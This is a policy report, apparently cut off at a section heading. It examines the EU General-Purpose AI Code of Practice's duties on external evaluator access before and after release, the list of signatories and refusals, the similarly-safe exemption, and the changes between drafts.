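# External evaluator access under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

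## The Code of Practice and its two duties towards outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. A company that signs the Code and keeps to it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three separately authored chapters, available on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In that chapter, signatories make two commitments to let independent outsiders test their models, one as part of the risk assessment before release and the other as part of the monitoring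 after release.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI for short. The Act has rules for finished AI products and a chapter on the models inside them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit's online copy of the law's text, includes the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many downstream products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before any release.

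In practice, the threshold for that definition is about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps used in training, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). The definition itself gives no figure.

Within this group, the Act singles out models with systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and users further along the chain. Because the definition refers to the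 most advanced models of the day, the threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the technology improves.

Alongside this moving test, the Act sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. In 2025, CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the chapter say they wrote it for an expected 5 to 15 providers, and warn that the 10²⁵ threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a fast way to contest the presumption. This matters for outside evaluation because it is much easier to find qualified testers for a dozen companies than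 for hundreds of models.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify who carries out the evaluations, so a provider could read it as satisfied by tests that its own staff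 design, run and mark. The role for outside evaluators comes from the Code.

These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) set enforcement to begin one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office could begin to request information, demand access to models or order recalls on 2 August 2026, while providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission also promised that during the first year it would presume good faith and would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it failed to implement all of them at once.

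### What a code of practice is for, and who wrote this one

The duties in Article 55 are broad. CSET points out that telling a company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives it little idea of what to do, or at least of what a regulator would accept. Codes of practice are meant to supply that detail. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk. It may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, and civil society, industry and academia may support the work. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself.

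The Code is also a stopgap that providers may rely on until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for such standards. A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Commission's FAQ suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code is a reference point even for providers that do not sign it. For those that do, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

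The law called for a code by 2 May 2025. The final version came ten weeks late, just over three weeks before the obligations began. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter and are named on the cover of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group, and Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung served as vice-chairs. The Commission had appointed them nine months before the final version appeared. Although the drafters were independent, providers commented on successive drafts, as did civil society groups and other experts. The chairs and vice-chairs describe difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but they also call the result the best framework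 of its kind in the world.

The Commission issued its opinion that the Code is adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the obligations began, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, an item on a digital-policy site. The AI Board, in which the member states sit, separately assessed the Code and reached the same conclusion. In July 2025, CSET expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. Article 56(6), as the Digital Omnibus reworded it in July 2026, provides for a lighter procedure in which the Commission assesses the Code, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

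Much of the chapter depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which companies could easily interpret differently. Partly for that reason, there is now a Signatory Taskforce to help signatories apply the Code coherently. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the AI Office announced its creation on 2 February 2026. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, and membership is optional. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, and a document titled Vademecum contains the rules of procedure and the list of members. The Taskforce discusses the safety chapter in some depth. Its third meeting covered forecasting future capabilities and scenarios of harmful manipulation, as CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting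 and harmful manipulation* reports. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office raised the use of real-world information about models in post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The post-release duty towards evaluators is in the part of the chapter on post-market monitoring.

### The ten commitments in outline

The chapter describes a risk management cycle that includes outside evaluation. Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. Commitments 2 to 4 cover identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. The identified risks always include four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model;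 cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must hold the model back or restrict it, add protections and repeat the assessment. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and Commitment 6 covers security against theft and unauthorised access. The signatory must carry out the whole process at least once before putting the model on the market.

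The last four commitments concern accountability. Under Commitment 7, the signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) for each model. Commitment 8 allocates responsibility for risk inside the company, Commitment 9 covers the reporting of serious incidents, and Commitment 10 covers record-keeping and the publication of summaries. Four appendices contain much of the practical detail. Appendix 3, on model evaluations, is the important one for outside testers.

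### Why outsiders should test at all

At nearly every point in this cycle, the signatory judges its own model. It writes the Framework, sets the level of risk it is willing to accept, designs the tests, interprets the scores and then decides whether to release a product it hopes to make money from.

A company under commercial pressure may interpret an ambiguous result generously. It may also test too weakly, even in good faith. If its staff do not prompt the model skilfully enough, or do not give it the tools a determined attacker would, they can miss a dangerous ability, and the low score makes the model look safe. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and Samwald and colleagues list it among the uncertainties for which a signatory must leave a safety margin. A second team with different methods and no stake in the launch might catch both kinds of error.

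Some evidence supports this worry. CSET observed in July 2025 that almost no companies had defined their thresholds for acceptable risk, and it cited a report in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. These findings describe practice before the Code took effect, and CSET uses them to argue for the chapter as a whole, not for outside evaluators in particular. They show that self-assessment had been weak, but not that outsiders would do better.

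A company that looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none may go ahead without one, but it must take the potential "additional uncertainty" into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This suggests that the drafters give less weight to an internal result without outside confirmation.

Outside testing also informs people who would otherwise depend on the developer's account. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, which CSET considers a serious limit on public scrutiny. The AI Office receives far more information, but in 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs considered it badly understaffed and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Office can therefore make good use of tests that others have run.

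### Two duties with the same number

The pre-release evaluation duty, in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, requires a signatory to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment. The post-release access duty, in Measure 3.5, requires the signatory to give an adequate number of such evaluators free access to a model already on the market. In both cases, "independent external" means that the evaluator does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and that the signatory does not control the evaluator's conclusions.

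| | Pre-release evaluation duty | Post-release access duty |
|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | Appendix 3.5 | Measure 3.5 |
| Purpose | To check the evidence on which the release decision rests | To find risks that earlier tests missed or that emerge in use |
| Timing | During the full risk assessment before release, and in later reassessments | While the model is on the market |
| What the signatory must secure | That outside tests take place | That evaluators can get in and test |
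| Who gets access | Qualified evaluators whom the signatory appoints | Evaluators whom it selects from applicants under published criteria |
| Who benefits most directly | The signatory's decision-makers and the AI Office | Independent researchers and the readers of their findings |

Although labelled "pre-release", the duty in Appendix 3.5 can arise again for a model that has been on sale for months, because a signatory must repeat the full risk assessment when, for example, the model's capabilities change materially. The signatory need not repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. Neither duty applies to a given risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

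Before release, the signatory must ensure that the external tests take place, unless an exemption applies. Offering access is not enough. After release, the signatory must provide access, but researchers decide whether to use it and what to study. They can publish their findings, and they are protected against retaliation if they meet certain conditions.

Two provisions in the chapter share the number 3.5, so a bare reference to "3.5" could mean either. Measure 3.5 is the fifth measure under Commitment 3, on risk analysis. Appendix 3.5 is the fifth part of Appendix 3, which Measure 3.2, on model evaluations, refers to. Confusing them matters in practice because hiring a specialist firm to test a model before launch does not give researchers access afterwards, and even a generous access programme for researchers does not replace the tests that should have informed the launch. Where the rules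 on Model Reports call for a signatory to explain its choice of outside evaluators, or the lack of any, they refer only to Appendix 3.5.

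## Which developers signed, signed in part or refused

Most of the leading Western AI developers have signed the Code and so accepted both duties towards outside evaluators. Meta has refused to sign. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and no Chinese developer is on the published list of signatories. The European Commission keeps the list on its page about the Code. On 9 September 2026, the list had 21 names and a separate note on xAI.

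Signing does not by itself require a company to let evaluators in, because both duties normally apply only to systemic-risk models. The Commission does not indicate on its list which signatories have such a model.

### Signatories that probably have systemic-risk models

The table sorts the signatories by how likely they are to have a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Systemic-risk model? | Signatories | Grounds |
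|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (this chapter only) | In 2025 CSET gave a model from each as an example of one above the threshold |
| Likely | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Each trains large general-purpose models of its own, but CSET did not name them as examples |
| Unlikely | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Mostly smaller or more specialised models |

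There is little doubt about Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, since their newer models probably needed at least as much training as the ones CSET named. Amazon and Microsoft are less clear because both also sell access to models that other companies developed. The original developer generally carries the duties for those models, so Amazon's and Microsoft's own duties depend on the size of the models they train themselves.

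Some of the fifteen companies in the bottom row are easy to classify. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI are known for image generators, and Fastweb is an Italian telecommunications company. IBM and Cohere are harder to classify because they train sizeable language models. Developers often keep their training figures secret, and any of these companies could cross the threshold with its next model.

On this count, seven of the developers that signed the chapter probably have to follow it. That is towards the lower end of the 5 to 15 providers the experts who wrote it expected it to apply to, but their estimate covered all providers, whether or not they signed.

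According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but is expected to specify which of its models it will treat under the chapter's measures. A small company could therefore have taken on evaluator duties even though the law's systemic-risk obligations do not apply to it. The public list does not show whether any has done so, because it mentions individual chapters only for xAI.

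According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in August 2026 and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. The Office therefore evidently has its own classification. The Commission has not named the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed only that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until the names are public, the sorting above remains an informed guess for all but the clearest cases.

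### How the list has changed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A newsletter of 3 February 2026, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, counted 29 signatories. The European Commission's page matched that count in April 2026, with 28 names plus a note on xAI.

By 1 August 2026 the European Commission had cut the list to its current 21 names. It had removed eight (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and added one, AI Studio Delta.

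The Commission does not say on the page why the names were removed. It warns that new signatures may take time to appear, which explains a late addition but not a removal. Its FAQ allows for several explanations. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and some may have done so. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be listed, so a company could have left the list without leaving the Code. And only current or potential future providers of general-purpose models may sign, so the AI Office may have found that some of the eight did not qualify.

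The eight names disappeared between April and the day before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers, which suggests that approaching enforcement played a part. A small company with no general-purpose model might well have reviewed its signature then, and the AI Office had an equally good reason to tidy its list. This is conjecture. The removals matter little for outside evaluation because none of the eight is known as a developer of frontier models. All seven developers that probably fall under the chapter were listed in April and remained listed in September.

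### Why companies signed

Companies gave mostly practical reasons for signing. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that his company would probably sign once it had read the documents. In the same interview, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

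Other companies signed despite their misgivings about the law. Google warned when it announced its signature that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral and several other European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code.

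The European Commission had given developers good reason to sign. In its invitation of 17 July, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it offered signatories more predictability and less administrative work, and said that it would focus enforcement on whether they kept to the Code. A company that expected to face the AI Act anyway could accept that offer without liking every measure in the Code, so a signature is weak evidence that a developer wanted outsiders to test its models. It may have judged that following the Code would be easier than proving compliance without it.

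### xAI's partial signature

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Its statement, which The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, expressed support for AI safety but called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It described the copyright provisions as overreach.

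Both evaluator duties are in the chapter that xAI accepted, so they bind xAI as they do any other signatory. For transparency and copyright, xAI has to demonstrate compliance with the Act by alternative adequate means. According to the Commission's FAQ, any provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code only for the obligations that chapter covers.

xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected parts of the Code that it disliked, so any objection it had to outside testing was not strong enough to outweigh the benefits of signing.

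SpaceX later acquired xAI, on 2 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In its filing for a stock market listing that May, SpaceX treated xAI as a subsidiary and cited the EU's AI Act among its regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

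There is no sign so far that the Commission regards xAI's commitment as having lapsed since SpaceX acquired the company. The Commission's note on xAI had the same wording in April and September 2026, both after the deal. If SpaceX, rather than xAI, began to offer the Grok models in the EU, xAI's signature might not cover them, because the signature form has to come from someone with authority to bind the provider.

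### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

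Kaplan did not name a particular measure in either of his two objections, so it is unclear whether he objected to outside evaluation. It would fit his second objection, about overreach, because Article 55 requires model evaluations but does not specify that outsiders must take part. xAI made a similar complaint at almost the same time, but about copyright.

In July, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that Meta was joining a separate code under the AI Act, on the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Signing it does not reverse Meta's refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code or commit the company to either evaluator duty. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the labelling code's signatories, alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

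Meta's position on the General-Purpose AI Code has not visibly changed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) noted on 30 July that Meta had still not signed, and the company was missing from the Commission's list in September. Meta did sign the labelling code, which shows that it does not reject voluntary codes under the Act on principle.

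### The absence of Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on the Commission's list. Their absence does not amount to a refusal like Meta's, because the list includes only companies that have signed and agreed to be named, and there is no deadline. An absent company may have decided against the Code, still be considering it or never have looked at it closely.

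The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Chinese developers often release their models under open licences, which let anyone download and run them, but this gives them little relief from the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if they have systemic risk. The same rules apply to the models that Meta releases openly.

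Arab 48 reported in October 2026 that the AI Office's August requests for information had gone to some Chinese firms, which the Commission did not name, and that the Office was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq, however, describes two sets of requests, one on safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and the other on training data and copyright. It gives the figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright set. It is therefore uncertain whether any Chinese developer has had to answer questions about outside testing.

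### What refusal changes in practice

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal obligations as one that does, and the AI Office can fine it for breaching them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A request for information does not by itself mean the recipient has done anything wrong.

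A provider that does not sign must instead prove compliance by reporting its measures to the AI Office and explaining how they meet the Act's requirements, for example through the gap analysis that the Commission suggests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the August requests that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This puts some pressure on providers that refused to match the chapter's content. If Meta did not use outside evaluators for a systemic-risk model, it would presumably have to explain why its own tests were enough. The FAQ does not settle whether the AI Office would accept that explanation.

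The Commission warns that providers outside the Code may also receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's life. It reasons that the AI Office will know less about how these providers work and will typically need more detail, including on changes they make to a model after release. The burden will depend on the AI Office's capacity. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that 38 people worked in its AI safety team.

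The difference is larger for independent researchers, because Meta and the Chinese developers have not taken on the post-release access duty. They could offer this access voluntarily, but a researcher they turned away could not cite Measure 3.5. Extra scrutiny by the AI Office would give access to the regulator and the experts it appoints, but researchers who choose their own questions would still depend on the company's goodwill.

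Meta could still sign the Code, and any current signatory could withdraw. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so they will have to decide again.

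## Deciding whether a model needs outside evaluation before release

When Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators before a model's release, they work in addition to the company's own staff. The company still has to run internal evaluations, and doing them well does not exempt it from using outside evaluators.

Samwald and colleagues framed the duty to apply separately to each systemic risk the signatory has identified. The signatory must arrange outside evaluation for each risk unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for that risk, or the signatory tried to appoint a qualified evaluator and failed. The duty covers the four specified systemic risks and any others the signatory has identified, such as a risk to critical infrastructure.

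### When a full assessment is due

A signatory needs outside evaluators only for the full risk assessment it must complete before release, not for the lighter tests it runs during development. It chooses when to run those tests, for example after a certain amount of training.

After release, the signatory must carry out a new full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for releasing the model no longer holds. Those grounds can include further training that made the model more capable, a connection to new tools, a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one, or better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version.

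A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. An update does not always require a new round of outside tests. For instance, if a new tool has made a model better at hacking, the signatory may be able to keep its earlier biology evaluation and redo only the cyber evaluation.

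### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

Developers often release several versions of a model, some smaller and cheaper than the original. If outside evaluators had to test every version for every risk, they would spend a lot of time on models that add little danger. A signatory can avoid this by showing that the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model".

To serve as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. In the latter case, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. The signatory must know the model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safety mitigations. The chapter presumes this knowledge for the signatory's own models, and for another developer's model if the signatory has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including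 its parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). In practice, this excludes most comparisons with a competitor's closed model. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

Under these conditions, a model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if no external evaluator tested it under the Code. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET named as systemic-risk models, were both on the market by then. A company's strongest new model will usually outscore models that old, so this exception mainly helps smaller models.

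Once it has a reference, the signatory compares the new model with it in three steps.

1. **Scenarios.** The signatory works out how the model could cause the harm in question. It must not reasonably foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model. A model that can operate a computer by itself might fail here even if it knows no more about hacking than its reference.
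2. **Benchmarks.** The signatory runs light-weight standard tests that are relevant to the risk and at least state of the art. All of the new model's scores must be lower than or equal to those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
3. **Other differences.** The signatory must know of no difference in architecture, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and must have no other reason to think that it is. This step can catch dangers that the scores miss. Two models may know equally much about pathogens, but the one that refuses dangerous requests is safer than the one that answers them.

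For these comparisons, the glossary defines a "model" as a single model version, so an exemption for one version does not automatically cover another with more tools or weaker safeguards.

The signatory must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin", because test scores contain errors and it may not know everything about the reference model. The margin partly offsets the tolerance for equal scores, though the chapter gives no figure for it. A new model that only just matches its reference passes the benchmark step as written, but a careful signatory should not rely on the match if scores on that test vary by several points between runs.

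The exemption's main weakness is that the company chooses the benchmarks and judges the results. If both models score close to the maximum on an easy test, it is hard to tell from the scores which is more dangerous. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such tests, but the company is the first to judge whether a benchmark meets it.

If each exempted model became the reference for the next, small increases in risk could add up without any outsider testing for them. The chapter does not expressly forbid this. However, a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the chapter elsewhere treats skipped outside evaluation as an unfinished part of that assessment. On a strict reading, an exempted model therefore cannot become a reference for the same risk.

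A reference model can also lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for the model it exempted or to complete everything it skipped, including outside evaluation. The exempted model can apparently stay on the market during that time, but the other rules still apply. If the incident also undermines the case for the exempted model, the signatory must reassess it within a reasonable time, which could be much shorter than six months.

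### An example with four benchmarks

Suppose a company has a large model that has completed the full assessment and qualifies as a safe reference model. The company now wants to release a smaller model, which it has trained further on programming. It runs one benchmark for each specified systemic risk, and higher scores mean more dangerous capabilities. The figures are invented.

| Risk | Reference model | Smaller model | Outside evaluation needed? |
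|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (biology test) | 71 | 58 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 46 | 46 | No |
| Loss of control | 33 | 25 | No |
| Cyber offence | 52 | 61 | Yes |

If the other conditions hold, the company needs outside evaluators only for cyber offence. It still has to evaluate the other risks internally.

The company should repeat the manipulation test to check that the tie is not a measurement error. A biology test covers only part of its category, so the smaller model would also need to score at or below the reference model on relevant chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. If the smaller model could browse the web and run code but the reference model could not, several risks might rise at once without changing the scores. The company might then need outside evaluation for all of those risks.

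The company could avoid even the cyber evaluation if it had another suitable reference model. Since the chapter defines a safe reference model "with regard to a systemic risk", a signatory can apparently use different reference models for different risks. An older model that had passed its own assessment and scored 65 on the cyber test might therefore qualify. Otherwise, the company would have to show that the nine-point increase does not materially increase risk, which would be hard for a model it had trained specifically on programming.

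### When the search for an evaluator fails

A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluation if it searched early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified, but still failed to appoint a qualified one. A qualified evaluator has the right expertise, adequate security and a willingness to protect confidential information. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a signatory that cannot find anyone to test for loss of control must still use the cyber evaluators it can find.

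Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If a four-week call for evaluators comes first, a company would need to start about two months before the planned release, and earlier to leave time for contracts.

A company that does not want outside evaluators could qualify for this exemption with a half-hearted search. It could publish a call with low pay and restrictive terms, wait four weeks and report that nobody suitable applied. Because the exemption covers a failure to *appoint* an evaluator, a company might also rely on it after finding a good candidate and failing to agree terms. An earlier draft had a narrower exemption, for signatories that failed to *identify* a qualified assessor after a "good faith effort".

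A company that uses no outside evaluators must justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report. The Office could compare that justification with other signatories' reports. If competitors had found evaluators for the same risk in the same months, a claim that none were available would look weak. But the Office may receive the justification only when the model is released, too late to insist on a better search. The requirement also applies only where "no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, this means a company that used an evaluator for biology would not have to explain its failed search for a cyber evaluator.

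A signatory whose search fails must also allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. This may change nothing for a model far below the company's risk limit, but it could mean stronger safeguards or a delayed release for a model close to the limit. The burden is therefore greatest where an outside check would be most useful, provided that the company applies the rule honestly. The chapter does not specify how much caution a missing evaluation calls for.

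The objection is serious, and the exemption will work only if the AI Office examines failed searches closely. But without the exemption, a shortage of evaluators could stop a company from releasing a safe model.

### How the rule changed between drafts

The drafters moved from a broad requirement to a limited one and then to the current default with exemptions. The first draft, which the Commission published on 14 November 2024, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* contrasted this with Recital 114, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, which refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The article also questioned whether anyone,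 including the AI Office, had the expertise to test the most complex models.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, summarised the reactions. Providers argued that there were still too few established evaluators and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that it would become a system of approval before release. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing, and some wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft.

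The second draft compromised by requiring outside assessment of a risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market, or if the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. It also exempted providers whose search for an outside assessor failed. To ease fears of an approval system, the drafters stressed that providers could disagree with outside assessors and would submit the results only at release.

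The final text is stricter than the second draft about comparisons between models, because a signatory needs a safe reference model and must meet detailed conditions. However, it drops the second draft's requirement that a company without enough expertise of its own use outside assessors even for a model that added no risk.

Several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access that the draft would give evaluators. It argued that existing practice was to give selected assessors access under strict conditions.

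The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment, but thought the Code's safeguards as a whole had weakened considerably since the first draft. Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies called the outside assessments "burdensome".

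Another unsigned submission in the lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, set out the industry case in more detail. It argued that the Code should not require outside assessment, and should encourage it only if a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The first two conditions closely resemble those in the second draft, which made outside assessment compulsory if either one was met.

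Exempting models that resemble ones already assessed drew less opposition. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, praised the third draft in its response, *EU AI Act*, for avoiding duplicate work on models derived from others. That draft's "safe originator models" appear to be forerunners of safe reference models, though the final text does not require a new model to be derived from its reference model.

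The dispute over the requirement itself is largely about the words "as appropriate" in Recital 114. In the industry submission, these words mean that each provider may choose between internal and outside testing. The drafters thought the Code could specify when outside testing was appropriate. The industry reading fits the recital's wording well, but it does not show that a voluntary code must leave the same choice open, since a provider that prefers to test internally need not sign. The drafters kept the requirement in the final text.

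### Questions the text leaves open

Appendix 3.5 refers to "evaluators" in the plural but sets no minimum number. The rules on Model Reports distinguish between models with no outside evaluator and those with "at least one", which suggests one can be enough. A single organisation could presumably cover several risks if it had expertise in each. It is also unclear how much of the internal testing outside evaluators should match. A company could hire one firm to run a narrow set of cyber tests and claim to have met the duty for that risk. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that was adequate.

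Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so a model that never does is exempt from the pre-release evaluation duty. The drafters knew that such models existed, since the second draft allowed signatories not to notify the AI Office of a model if they had strong reason to believe they would not release it in the EU.

The rest of the chapter partly covers internal use. Its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory, and the signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. When a signatory releases a model, the assessment also covers related internal versions with few or no safeguards. But Appendix 3.5 does not require outside evaluation of a separate, more capable model that the signatory keeps internal. This matters most for loss of control, which the chapter defines to include risks from models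 that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. A signatory could use a model for such work long before releasing it, or without releasing it.

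## Choosing evaluators who are qualified and independent

A signatory that needs outside evaluators chooses them itself. The Code does not require it to use an approved list or get the AI Office's consent. The company therefore has to judge whether a candidate is competent to test for the risk and independent of the company, even though the company has an interest in the result. The chapter gives fairly concrete guidance on competence but only one sentence on independence, in the glossary. Both the AI Office and evaluators have tried to make that sentence more precise.

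### What counts as competence

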